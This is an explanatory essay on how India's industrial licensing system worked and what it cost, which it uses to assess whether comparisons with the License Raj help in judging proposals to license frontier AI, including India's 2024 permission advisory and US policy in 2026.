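# India's License Raj as a warning against licensing frontier AI

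## How did India's industrial licenses work, and who gained from them?

The License Raj was India's system of industrial licensing and related controls. It rested on a 1951 law, and the government dismantled most of it in 1991. Under this system, a private firm in much of Indian industry needed a government license to set up a factory, expand its capacity or add a product. C. Rajagopalachari, an independence leader who became a critic of economic controls, coined the name as a play on "British Raj" (*raj* is Hindi for rule). Critics blame the system for slow growth, corruption and the protection of established firms. Opponents of frontier AI licensing now cite it too. Such licensing would require developers to get government permission to train or release the most capable general-purpose AI models. How far the comparison holds depends on how the Indian system worked in practice.

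### What the law required

Parliament passed the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951 in October of that year, and it took effect in May 1952. It applied to factories in a schedule of listed industries if they had at least 50 workers, or 100 if they ran without power. Anyone other than the central government needed a license to set up a new undertaking in those industries, and the license could carry conditions on location and minimum size. A 1953 amendment extended the requirement to existing firms that wanted to make a "new article". That term covered any product under a different heading of the schedule and any trademarked or patented product that the firm had not been making when it registered or got its license, so a new brand could count as a new article.

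Firms also needed a license for "substantial expansion", which the Act never defined as a percentage. Officials read it as anything above 10 percent of licensed capacity, and from late 1966 as anything above 25 percent. Members of parliament kept asking for a proper definition. In May 1973 the ministry gave a group of officials three months to work on this and other amendments, and the group had still not finished when the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Industrial Licensing* (1974) came out the following April. (The Lok Sabha is the lower house of India's parliament.)

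In 1966 the Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans, asked the Bombay economist R. K. Hazari to review the licensing system. His final report, *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (1967), lists the aims that officials gave him. Licensing was meant to steer investment toward the plan's targets, prevent monopoly and concentrated wealth, and protect small producers from large ones. It was also meant to bring in new entrepreneurs, spread industry across the regions and encourage modern plants of an economic size. From 1957 officials also used licensing to ration foreign exchange, which soon became very important because imports made up about two-thirds of the equipment spending in the applications Hazari studied.

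In the interim version of his report (1966), Hazari wrote that the original idea had considerable justification up to a point, since a market without adequate infrastructure could not have industrialized the country by itself. But he complained that the Planning Commission had never ranked its priority projects or told officials what to do when the aims conflicted, as they were bound to when money was short.

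### One application, step by step

Suppose a firm in 1965 wants to build 10,000 scooters a year, with machinery and know-how from an Italian partner. (A very small plant might not have needed a license, since most new undertakings with fixed assets up to 2.5 million rupees were exempt from 1964.) The firm applies to the industry ministry, where officials check the product against three lists, which they can revise every six months. If scooters are on the free list, the ministry issues the license itself. If they are on the rejection list, it turns the firm away on the ground that existing licenses already provide enough capacity.

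If scooters are on the third list, the merit list, the application goes to the Licensing Committee. *Industrial Licensing* (F. A. Mehta, 1969) described this committee as the central coordinating link of the system. The committee works from a summary of the case. Hazari found many of these summaries incomplete, missing the proposed investment or even the state where the factory would be built. The committee can approve, reject or defer the application, and it sometimes reopens a case at the request of the applicant or the host state.

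From 1964, a firm whose application was approved first received a letter of intent, valid for a fixed period, and had to collect further consents before the ministry would convert it into a license. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Industrial Licensing* (1972) gives the order: approval of the agreement with the foreign partner, clearance to import machinery, then any other clearances the project needed. To raise money by selling shares, a company also needed the consent of the Controller of Capital Issues, an official under the finance ministry.

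Permission to import machinery was the hardest approval to get. A separate Capital Goods Committee handled it, and by 1966 the government had for more than five years let private firms import machinery only against foreign loans, foreign investment or similar financing. Hazari called this an inversion of planning, because a project could move up the queue on the strength of its foreign partner's credit, regardless of its importance to the plan.

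Firms could wait years even after receiving a license. On January 1, 1964, 251 licensed projects had been waiting more than a year for foreign exchange, and 93 of them held licenses from 1960 or earlier, so those firms had waited at least three years. The rules of 1952 set time limits for deciding applications, but in 1974 the Estimates Committee was still pressing for those limits to be formally extended to the letter of intent.

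The steps described here involve fewer than ten bodies, which was enough to stall a factory for years. Popular accounts often say that up to 80 agencies had to approve a project. The usual source is a BBC page from 1998, seven years after most licensing ended, and it is too weak to rely on for a count. In a Lok Sabha debate in March 1969, a member who raised the same grievance spoke only of "many agencies" that examined investment, location, foreign exchange and plant.

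A license fixed the product, the capacity and usually the location. Even if its scooters sold well, a firm needed new permission to make more scooters than its license allowed or to use part of the plant for tractors. The government could also revoke a license if the holder took no effective steps to build, but Hazari found very little follow-up of any kind.

### What a license was worth

Licensing limited how many scooters Indian makers could produce in total, and import controls kept foreign scooters out. If each scooter therefore sold for 1,000 rupees more than it would in a competitive market, a permit to make 10,000 scooters a year would be worth 10 million rupees a year to its holder. Economists call this a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, earned here by holding a scarce permit.

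A firm will spend up to 10 million rupees a year to get or keep that permit. This spending is rent-seeking because it secures a rent without producing more scooters. If two firms each see an even chance of winning, each may spend up to 5 million, and together they can use up the whole rent. Some of the effort goes into winning over officials. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

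The word "rent-seeking" comes from Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Economists already knew that an import quota could have the same effects as a tariff that cut imports by the same amount. Krueger showed that the quota does more harm than the tariff once people compete for import licenses. In her model, a country grows food and exports some of it to pay for imported goods, and labor is the only input. A quota raises importers' earnings above the farm wage, so people leave farming to compete for licenses. The country then produces less food without getting any more imports.

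The form of the waste depends on how officials hand out the licenses. If they allot imported materials in proportion to factory size, a firm with idle machines can still profit by installing more. If they use their own judgment, firms pay for trips to the capital, offer bribes or hire officials when they retire. Krueger argued that bribes also cause waste, rather than just transferring money, because people will spend years getting degrees and waiting for government posts that bring in bribes.

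Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 were worth 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Writers on the License Raj like to cite this figure, but it is easy to misuse. It excludes industrial licensing, which she left out "for lack of any valid basis on which to estimate its value." Import licenses account for 10.3 billion rupees, about 70 percent of the total, and that part rests on one assumption. A government committee on corruption had reported that import licenses were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value, and Krueger, to be cautious, assumed they were worth 75 percent of the value of that year's imports. Most of the rest comes from goods under price or distribution controls, such as steel, cement and cars, with smaller sums for railways, credit and public investment.

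The 7.3 percent figure measures the rents people competed for, not the value of industrial licenses. Those rents equal the waste only if competitors spend their full value trying to win them. Sharif Mohammad and John Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, assumed that they do. They also counted controls on capital, goods and labor markets, and put the total at 30 to 45 percent of national output for 1980–81. That high range reflects their assumption as much as conditions in India.

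The rents were partly intended. Hazari thought licensing had helped create an urge to industrialize in the late 1950s, partly because a license implicitly promised a near-monopoly. By 1966 he saw much less need for that promise.

### What the large business houses did with their licenses

Much of Indian private industry belonged to business houses, groups of companies under common control, often by a family. Hazari found that 28 of these houses received 21 percent of license approvals but 38 percent of the approved investment between 1959 and June 1966. The Birla group stood out, making 938 applications from 1957 to June 1966, counting repeats, for almost every kind of product India could make outside basic steel and power generation. The Licensing Committee approved 375 of them.

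Many of these approved proposals seem never to have been carried out. Some 209 approved Birla proposals that needed imported machinery had no recorded clearance from the Capital Goods Committee. Hazari also checked the accounts of several Birla companies that applied repeatedly. One of them, Manjushree Industries, held licenses or letters of intent for acrylic fiber, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, though it had a share capital of 5,000 rupees and practically no assets.

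A business house could block rivals by collecting licenses it didn't use. For the rejection list, officials judged whether a product had enough capacity by adding up licenses, whether or not the factories existed. A house with enough unused licenses for a product could therefore get rivals turned away without making anything. Even its rejected and deferred applications kept a place in the queue ahead of newcomers. Hazari concluded that the Birlas tended to "pre-empt" the capacity open for licensing.

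Hazari was careful about how much this proved. He said the Birlas failed to follow up about half their licenses, but warned that only someone "in a rash mood" would say so, since the two committees' files did not match. Another 119 Birla proposals had import clearance but did not appear in the licensing papers he could see. He called it an open question whether the group's applications had kept competitors out. His figures also show that size alone did not decide who gained, and that the advantage went to houses that were good at applying. Tata, the largest house, came second to Birla in the number of applications, but Hazari thought it hardly active for a group of its standing. Martin Burn, another major group, put in no applications in 1959 or from 1964 to mid-1966.

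The government then appointed a fuller inquiry under Subimal Dutt, a senior civil servant, whose 1969 report was harsher. According to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*, a summary by an archive on India's economic reforms, the Dutt Committee found that officials had granted the same business house several licenses in the same industry, often for excessive capacity and in collusion with the applicants. Some firms had used permits for imported machinery to build beyond their approved capacity, then asked the government to legalize the excess. The committee still wanted to keep licensing, in a modified form.

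Business responded with *An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969), an unsigned pamphlet that used the committee's own tables to argue that the evidence did not support its verdict. It said the 73 large houses held only 23.8 percent of licenses, according to the Indian Liberals archive's summary, and had used them at least as well as other firms had. The point about their share of licenses is weaker than it looks, because Hazari's 28 houses also had about a fifth of approvals by number but nearly two-fifths by investment. The point about use has more force, because a license that goes unused for lack of foreign exchange looks the same in a table as one hoarded to block a rival.

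The kind of collusion that Dutt alleged counts as capture, but most of what Hazari described did not require corrupt officials. It required only a committee that had too many applications, did not rank its priorities and habitually counted capacity that existed on paper as real.

The regions planners had hoped to help gained less than intended. Three of the more industrial states, Maharashtra, West Bengal and Madras, took about 46 percent of approved investment between 1959 and 1966. The government could refuse a license for a factory in Bombay, but the ministry's top official told the Estimates Committee in 1973 that it had "no way of compelling people" to build where the government wanted.

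### The 1969 monopolies law and the end of licensing

Parliament responded to the big houses by adding a second layer of permission. The Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969 required large houses to get separate government approval before they set up a new undertaking or expanded an existing one. The act grew out of a bill that an earlier inquiry had drafted, as The 1991 Project's *Report of the Monopolies Inquiry Commission* recounts. The licensing policy of 1970 then confined the large houses mostly to core industries, heavy investment and exports. The government also reserved a growing list of products for small producers, which reached 124 by 1973, and planned to expand it to 184.

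Economic controls in the 1970s both protected and restricted India's large business houses. Import controls kept out foreign goods, and licensing kept out many domestic rivals. But the houses could not freely expand their protected businesses, because their growth depended on officials.

In 1966 the government "delicensed" 40 industries, including cement, bicycles and sewing machines, removing their need for a license. It then tightened controls around 1970 with the monopolies law and the new licensing policy, and in 1973 with a foreign exchange law that made most foreign-owned companies cut their foreign stake to 40 percent. Governments relaxed some controls from the late 1970s. In 1985 Rajiv Gandhi's government delicensed more industries and introduced "broad-banding", which let a firm switch between related products without a new license.

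A payments crisis led to the larger change. By 1991 India's foreign exchange reserves covered only about three weeks of imports, and the government turned to the International Monetary Fund. On July 24, 1991, the government of P. V. Narasimha Rao, with Manmohan Singh as finance minister, abolished industrial licensing for all but 18 industries. The same policy statement lifted the asset limits in the monopolies law, so large business houses could expand without the extra permission. The list of products reserved for small producers remained, and governments removed most of the items only in the 2000s.

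## How much did licensing cost India?

No one has a reliable figure for what industrial licensing alone cost India. Economists have studied how the whole economy grew under controls and how particular industries changed after the government stopped requiring licenses for them. The growth record makes the controls look disastrous, but the industry studies mostly find smaller effects.

### Slow growth under many controls at once

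From the 1950s to the 1970s India's output grew by about 3.5 percent a year, a pace the economist Raj Krishna called the "Hindu rate of growth." This was still much faster than under colonial rule. S. Sivasubramonian, who reconstructed the national accounts in *The National Income of India in the Twentieth Century* (2000), estimated that output grew by about 1 percent a year in the last half-century of British rule, barely faster than population.

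India did badly compared with other countries of the time. In *From "Hindu Growth" to Productivity Surge*, Rodrik and Subramanian (2005) found that output per worker rose by 1.3 percent a year in India between 1960 and 1980, and by 4.2 percent in the average East Asian economy. Among the regions compared, only sub-Saharan Africa did worse. At those rates, output per worker grew by about 30 percent in India over the two decades and more than doubled in East Asia.

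That gap is too crude a measure of what licensing cost. The governments that licensed factories also restricted imports, kept much of heavy industry in public ownership, made it hard for large firms to lay off workers and reserved products for small producers. Any of these policies could have slowed growth, and they often applied to the same firms in the same years. Writers also use "License Raj" to refer to different parts of this mix. *Dismantling the License Raj* (Irwin 2025), for example, is about the path to the trade reforms of 1991.

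The rules reserving products for small firms lowered output on their own. In *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (2014), García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas modeled an economy in which the law caps the size of some firms, and fitted it to Indian plant data for 2001. In their model, lifting the reservations raises output per worker by 6.8 percent in manufacturing and 2 percent in the whole economy. A simple comparison of India with East Asia would include that loss in the cost of licensing.

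### Did growth speed up because controls loosened?

The view that controls did the most to slow India's growth goes back to Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai's *India: Planning for Industrialization* (1970). They argued that firms protected from domestic and foreign competition had little reason to cut costs or improve their products.

Panagariya (2004), in *India in the 1980s and 1990s*, reports that imports other than oil and cereals fell from 7 percent of GDP in 1957–58 to 3 percent in 1975–76. India already allowed almost no imports of consumer goods, so the fall came in machinery, materials and components, and by about 1976 the equipment in many industries was obsolete. Licensing restricted these imports further, because a factory's approved capacity limited how much machinery and raw material it could import.

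If controls were holding back India's growth, it should have picked up when the government lifted them. Rodrik and Subramanian date the pickup to more than a decade before the 1991 reforms, which are popularly credited with it. Output grew by 3.0 percent a year in the 1970s, 5.9 percent in the 1980s and 5.6 percent in the 1990s. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, fell by 0.5 percent a year in the 1970s and then rose by 2.5 percent a year in the 1980s. When they ran a statistical test for a single break on four measures of income and productivity, they found it in 1979 every time. Yet just before the 1991 reforms, 60 to 80 percent of industry was still subject to licensing and controls.

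They rejected most of the other usual explanations. Trade had not opened up, since average effective protection rose from 115 percent in the early 1980s to 126 percent in the late 1980s. Farm productivity improved, but productivity in manufacturing and services improved more. Higher public investment could explain a good part of the growth, but only if it takes about five years to raise productivity.

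Rodrik and Subramanian's own explanation is a change in the government's attitude. When Indira Gandhi returned to power in 1980, she dropped her hostility to private business and courted established firms. They call the shift pro-business rather than pro-market because it made those firms more profitable without exposing them to many new competitors. They tested this explanation on 21 states. States whose ruling party was allied with the national government grew no faster than others in the 1960s and 1970s, but much faster in the 1980s.

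States that already had more formal manufacturing tended to grow faster in the 1980s. The correlation between a state's growth and its existing formal manufacturing rose from −0.08 in the 1970s to 0.42 in the 1980s. Firms had built much of this industry under the old controls, so Rodrik and Subramanian thought the earlier regime had left behind a useful manufacturing base.

An attitude is hard to test. Their argument also supports critics of licensing more than it first seems to, because they count easier expansion for existing firms among the pro-business policies, and limits on expansion were a central part of licensing.

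Panagariya had already answered an earlier version of the argument from Rodrik and the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong. He asked how officials could have shown businesses a new attitude except by changing policies or the way they applied them. He also thought the growth of the 1980s was fragile. It averaged only 4.8 percent a year from 1981–82 to 1987–88, slightly less than in the five years to 1979. Growth of 7.6 percent a year in 1988–91, after Rajiv Gandhi's main reforms, raised the decade's average.

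Panagariya thinks those reforms went deeper than people usually recognize. By 1990 the government had delicensed 31 industries and let firms import 1,329 kinds of capital goods without a license, up from 79 in 1976. It raised the asset threshold in the monopolies law fivefold, which freed 90 of the 180 large business houses from limits on growth in their established lines of business. After it ended price and distribution controls on cement, new producers entered the market, the black market disappeared, and the open-market price soon fell to the old controlled price.

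Panagariya gave loosening only part of the credit. Good harvests, a cheaper rupee and heavy borrowing also helped, though he thought the borrowing could not last. India's foreign debt more than tripled in nine years, reaching $64.4 billion by 1989–90, and government deficits averaged 10.1 percent of GDP in the second half of the decade.

He also distrusted the estimated date of the break in growth. One researcher's test put it at 1980 using GDP but 1987 using GNP, although the two series are nearly identical. GDP had also dropped by 5.2 percent in 1979–80, which inflates any growth rate measured from that year. In *The 1991 Reforms, Indian Economic Growth, and Social Progress*, Agarwal and Whalley (2013) went further and doubted that growth had accelerated after the mid-1980s reforms.

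Rodrik and Subramanian are right that growth in the 1980s was far above the old rate while most of industry still needed licenses. Licensing therefore can't have made faster growth impossible. But growth was fastest after the largest loosening, so it's hard to say that the loosening didn't matter. National growth rates probably can't show how much licensing mattered, because too much else changed at the same time.

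### Comparing delicensed industries with the rest

The government delicensed some industries before others, which makes a sharper test possible. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) followed formal manufacturing in 16 states from 1980 to 1997, with an average of 64 industries in the sample. The government delicensed about a third of industries in 1985 and about half in 1991. Both waves followed an unexpected change of leader, so firms had little chance to prepare.

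After delicensing, the number of factories in an industry rose by about 6 percent compared with industries still under license. Output rose by about 3 percent on average, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect on output was positive in nine states and negative in seven.

Aghion and colleagues traced part of the split to labor law. They scored each state's amendments to the Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 as +1 if they favored workers, −1 if they favored employers and 0 if neutral, then added up the scores over time. They estimated this equation:

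log output = state-industry effect + industry-year effect + state-year effect + θ × (delicensed × labor score) + error

The first three terms control for permanent features of an industry in a given state, nationwide shocks to that industry in a given year, and statewide shocks that year. θ then measures whether delicensing helped less where the law favored workers. The estimate was −0.054, so each extra pro-worker point was associated with about 5 percent less output after delicensing.

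By 1997, output was around 10 percent higher in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, and 18 percent lower in West Bengal, than it would have been if labor law had made no difference to the effect of delicensing. These are only relative gains and losses, because the industry-year terms absorb any nationwide effect of delicensing. The labor score is also crude, since it gives minor and major amendments the same weight. But the result held when Aghion and colleagues dropped any single state, and when they used the labor laws of 1980, before any of the delicensing they studied.

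The effect of delicensing depended on labor productivity as well as labor law. Within an industry, the states with the highest labor productivity gained much more output than those in the middle, and the least productive states fell behind.

*Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions* (Chari 2009), a draft of a paper published in 2011, looked at productivity instead of output and found a much larger effect. Chari used four rounds of the government's factory survey between 1982–83 and 1990–91, covering 211 narrowly defined industries. The government deregulated 41 of these industries in 1985. In those 41, existing factories first expanded and some closed, and then many new ones opened from 1988 to 1991. Chari attributed the early expansion to lifting limits on size and the later openings to lifting limits on entry.

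He then used a model to estimate how these changes affected total factor productivity. The estimated gain was nearly 22 percent in the deregulated industries, with 15 to 16 points coming from easier entry and 5 to 6 from easier expansion. (The draft's abstract reverses these two shares.) He needed a model because the survey does not track the same factory from one round to the next. The model treats licensing as an entry fee plus a tax on output. It also assumes that no firm can influence the market price, an awkward assumption for a system that often gave license holders something close to a monopoly.

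The 22 percent gain also needs scaling down before it can be compared with national growth. The deregulated industries produced about 24 percent of formal manufacturing output in 1983, so the gain is worth roughly 5 percent across formal manufacturing. Aghion and colleagues put formal manufacturing at about 9 percent of total output in the states they studied, so the direct gain to the economy is around half a percent. This is well short of the full cost of licensing. Most industries still needed licenses after 1985, and they also got some relief that year, which narrowed the measured gap between them and the deregulated industries. The calculation also leaves out any effect on the rest of the economy.

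According to Panagariya, 16 of the 25 industries on the 1985 delicensing list had been exempt from licensing since 1975. If so, comparing industries before and after 1985 may understate the effect of delicensing, because some of them had less left to gain from it.

Alfaro and Chari (2014), in *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size*, found that after delicensing, resources were better allocated and the number of small firms grew, but large incumbents kept growing and stayed dominant.

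The most skeptical results come from Bollard, Klenow and Sharma (2013), in *India's Mysterious Manufacturing Miracle*. They compared productivity growth in formal manufacturing plants in 1980–92 and 1993–2007 and found a large but imprecisely estimated speedup. The speedup came from improvements inside plants with 200 or more workers, and they found no pickup from output shifting toward more productive plants. They could not robustly link an industry's productivity growth to delicensing, tariff cuts, looser rules on foreign investment or the end of small-firm reservations. In an earlier draft, Klenow, Sharma and Bollard (2011) estimated that these reforms together explained less than a quarter of productivity growth, even on a generous reading.

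Harrison, Martin and Nataraj (2011), in *Learning Versus Stealing*, found that shifts in market share raised productivity just after 1991. But most of the productivity gain from 1985 to 2004 came from improvements in the average firm, which they credited to the trade and foreign investment reforms.

Chari's findings differ from those of Bollard and colleagues partly because they cover different periods. Chari measured gains that had arrived by 1991, which fall within the earlier period that Bollard and colleagues used as their baseline. But dates don't explain the whole difference. All of Chari's gain comes from better producers taking over from worse ones, and Bollard and colleagues were surprised to find no increase in that process among large plants after 1992.

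### South Korea directed investment too

South Korea's experience makes it hard to blame India's slow growth on state direction in itself. From the 1960s the South Korean government controlled bank lending and steered large private firms into chosen industries, and the country grew much faster than India. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden attributed the difference to the conditions the government attached to its support. Korean firms got cheap credit and protection from imports, but they had to meet performance targets, above all for exports, and the government could withdraw its support if they failed.

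Vivek Chibber's *Locked in Place* (2003) is about why India did not do the same. He argued that Indian business organized after independence to defeat planners who wanted to attach conditions to state support. Firms with a protected home market had little to gain from such conditions, while Korean firms had a reason to accept them because they wanted the state's help to sell abroad. Hazari's finding that officials did very little to follow up the licenses they issued fits this account well. If Amsden and Chibber are right, India's main mistake was to protect firms without demanding much in return.

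Critics reply that Korea succeeded for other reasons. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) gave most of the credit to high saving, schooling, sound public finances and exports, and concluded that promoting particular industries had generally not worked. Panagariya argued that no country sustains rapid growth without low or falling trade barriers.

Discipline is hard to separate from openness in the Korean case, because the government judged firms by their exports. Foreign customers could buy elsewhere if a firm's goods were poor or expensive. Indian officials had no comparable test for a factory that sold only at home, and they could hardly have imposed Korean-style export targets while keeping factories short of imported machinery and parts.

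### What the estimates have in common

None of these economists defends the Indian system as it stood, and the industry studies broadly agree that delicensing let more factories open. The economists disagree about how much that mattered. Panagariya treats the loosening of licenses and import controls as a major cause of faster growth. Rodrik and Subramanian argue that the reforms of the 1980s were too small and too late to have started the faster growth, and Bollard and colleagues could not link the later gains in manufacturing to delicensing.

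The record since then suggests that licensing was only one of several things holding India back. Gupta, Hasan and Kumar (2009), in *Big Reforms but Small Payoffs*, pointed out that Indian manufacturing never took off as it did in other fast-growing countries, despite substantial reforms from the mid-1980s. Services led growth instead, and the industries that did well were mostly those that use a lot of capital or skilled labor, even though India's great advantage was plentiful labor.

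The factory studies begin in 1980 or later, when Indian industry had already spent almost three decades adapting to licenses. They can show what firms did after the government lifted the licensing requirement, but not how Indian industry would have developed without licensing.

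## Who compares AI licensing to the License Raj, and what are they objecting to?

Critics in India made the clearest use of the comparison after the government told companies in March 2024 to get its permission before releasing some AI models. They called this a return of the License Raj. Outside India, many opponents of AI licensing make similar complaints but cite other historical examples. Few of the measures they oppose are licenses in the strict sense.

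### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024, weeks before a general election, a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Its answer mentioned that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law.

On March 1 his Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms a short advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Platforms needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or "unreliable". They had to label such models as fallible and make sure that no AI on their systems showed bias or threatened the integrity of elections. If their tools could produce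 deepfakes, they had to attach a permanent identifier to the output. The requirements took effect immediately, and platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

The ministry did not define "unreliable", and every chatbot of the time made mistakes. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory*, a list of concerns from Indian developers, founders and lawyers, notes that the ministry had not named an office to apply to, described a procedure or set a standard for testing. Under the License Raj, a scooter maker in 1965 at least knew which committee would decide on its application.

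The Wire, an Indian news site, wrote that the advisory could bring in "another variant of the license raj". The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reported the same warning from technologists and industry experts, but named none of them. Other critics raised similar objections without using the term. Bindu Reddy, who runs the American company Abacus.AI, predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through", and said this was how monopolies thrive. Pratik Desai, the founder of an AI startup for Indian farmers, called the advisory "terrible and demotivating".

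These critics were objecting to delay, paperwork and official discretion, and the License Raj had plenty of all three. But the 2024 advisory had a different purpose. Officials under the License Raj rationed factory capacity and foreign exchange. The advisory didn't limit how many models companies could offer, and much of it dealt with what chatbots and their users might publish before an election. Chandrasekhar defended it as product safety, arguing that nobody takes a car or a microprocessor straight from the lab to the public.

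Ministers began announcing exemptions within days. On March 4 Chandrasekhar posted on X that only large platforms, not startups, would need permission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, then excluded platforms working in health care or agriculture, as The Wire (2024) reported, and said that the advisory was not a "regulatory framework." None of this was in the advisory's text, which made no distinction by size. The developers Hasgeek heard from could not tell whether a minister's posts had legal force.

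Indian developers had feared that a permission rule would crush startups and leave the market to Big Tech. The exemptions for startups shifted the burden mainly to large American companies. The Internet Governance Project thought this could hurt competition too. It pointed to Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that also made up many facts when it launched that year but drew much less attention than Gemini. Mihir Sharma, a columnist who thought the advisory heavy-handed, remarked that nobody in New Delhi would complain if domestic rivals gained an advantage.

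On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the status report. According to Inc42, an Indian startup news site, the new version went to eight large services, including Facebook, Google and the Indian social network ShareChat. The Indian AI developers Krutrim and Sarvam did not receive it.

The new text loosened the permission requirement but was stricter in other ways. In *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), the law firm JSA noted that the duties now covered every platform, despite what the minister had said about size. Platforms also had to be able to trace anyone who altered a deepfake, as well as the person who first made it. JSA doubted that either version was binding, because the ministry had not made clear which legal power it was using.

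The permission rule lasted two weeks, too short to show whether it would have caused the delays its critics expected. It also may not have had the whole government's support. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) reports that an official attributed the idea to another agency's influence rather than to the ministry.

India then avoided AI legislation for more than two years. The ministry published voluntary guidelines in November 2025, and the following month the government told parliament that a single AI law was not needed at that stage. By October 2026 Vaishnaw had changed his mind and said that the risks of AI justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) quotes no draft obligations.

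American policy may have helped to change the mood. In July the ministry's top civil servant observed that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now controlling access to some frontier models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper by early November. It had not appeared by December 6, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported. It is still unclear whether India will again require AI developers to seek permission.

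### Did Indian software grow because nobody licensed it?

A more ambitious version of the comparison relies on the history of Indian software. Under the License Raj, business houses collected licenses, kept rivals out and profited from the lack of competition. Software avoided this system, the argument goes, because officials thought the industry too small to bother with, and because the first firms worked in special export zones with looser rules. By the time the industry was making real money, no politician could risk bringing it under control. Governments that regulate generative AI early would therefore be doing the reverse of what worked in India. On this view, they should ban a few unacceptable kinds of product and otherwise leave developers alone.

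This is partly right, because the 1951 Act applied to factories, and a firm that wrote programs did not need one. But it did need a computer, and in the 1970s computers were imported, subject to permits and heavy duties. N. R. Narayana Murthy, a founder of the software company Infosys, has often described the long wait and many trips to Delhi it took to import one in the early 1980s. Firms coped partly by sending their programmers abroad to work on clients' machines.

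The government was also involved in the software industry, and Richard Heeks's *India's Software Industry* (1996) is a history of its policies. From 1972 officials let firms import computers if they promised to earn the foreign exchange back by exporting software, an arrangement similar to South Korea's with its manufacturers. The state opened an export zone for electronics in Bombay in 1973 and paid for the engineering colleges that trained many of the programmers. Even its hostility to foreign companies helped local firms. IBM left India in 1978 rather than give up majority ownership of its Indian business, and Indian companies took over some of its work.

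In 1984 the government made computers easier and cheaper to import. Around 1990 it began building software parks with satellite links and duty-free equipment, and it stopped taxing profits from software exports. Those exports rose from roughly $130 million in 1990–91 to about $4 billion in 1999–2000.

That boom came after the state had loosened controls and given the industry a good deal of help, while foreign demand for cheap programmers was growing quickly. The history is good evidence that import controls held software back. But officials had been writing policies for the industry since the early 1970s, so the history gives little support to the idea that it grew because they had overlooked it.

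### Critics who do not mention India

Many people who dislike AI licensing never bring up the License Raj. Sharma's own examples of Indian overregulation were recent. He mentioned drones, which India banned or tightly restricted until 2021, and mobile payments, which the central bank limited to registered banks in 2008.

Some critics base their objection on the economics of the AI industry. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* responds to proposals to let only licensed organizations build the most advanced models, much as governments try to limit nuclear weapons. Its main complaint, stated in the subtitle, is that "non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". This comes close to what Hazari suspected of the Birlas, but the argument doesn't depend on evidence from India. If a license is expensive to get, companies that already have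 money and lawyers will find it easier to get one.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI policy until the summer of 2026, uses American regulators as his examples. In a July interview for the podcast Law, disrupted, he said nobody wanted a process in which lawyers must apply to an agency before a company can launch a model. He cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, and the regulation of nuclear power, but never mentioned India. He wrongly said that no reactor had won approval for more than thirty years before the Trump administration. The US regulator licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012.

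Comparing AI licensing to the FDA's drug approval is a different argument from comparing it to the License Raj. The FDA examines whether a drug is safe and effective, and its critics say it takes too long or asks for too much proof. India's Licensing Committee mostly decided who could invest, in what and how much. Someone could therefore think the FDA is worth its delays and still see no value in the Licensing Committee.

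### What is on the table in the United States

Developers can usually train and release a model without government permission, but a strict licensing rule requires them to get approval first. The requirement can apply at different points. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one design in which a developer gets a single license before starting work and must meet conditions throughout training and deployment to keep it. A government that can only stop a model after the fact has a different power, because developers may proceed unless it objects.

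The best-known proposal for a real license came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted by Brookings) and could revoke the license of any developer that broke safety standards. Congress did not create the agency.

Bharath Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The agencies were then to design a framework in which developers could volunteer an unreleased model and ask whether it fell within the framework's scope. According to Krishnan, the text of the order rules out a licensing regime.

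Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by switching off both models for all its customers. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, repeats an official's account, first reported by Axios, that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the models back but failed to persuade it. Transformer concluded that "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model".

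The shutdown was temporary, and by late July Krishnan was describing Fable as a product anyone could use. He said the models' hacking abilities had surprised the government, and officials had wanted time to protect power plants and water systems. John Quinn, who interviewed him, said the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Bharath Reddy writes that within weeks of the order, officials had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

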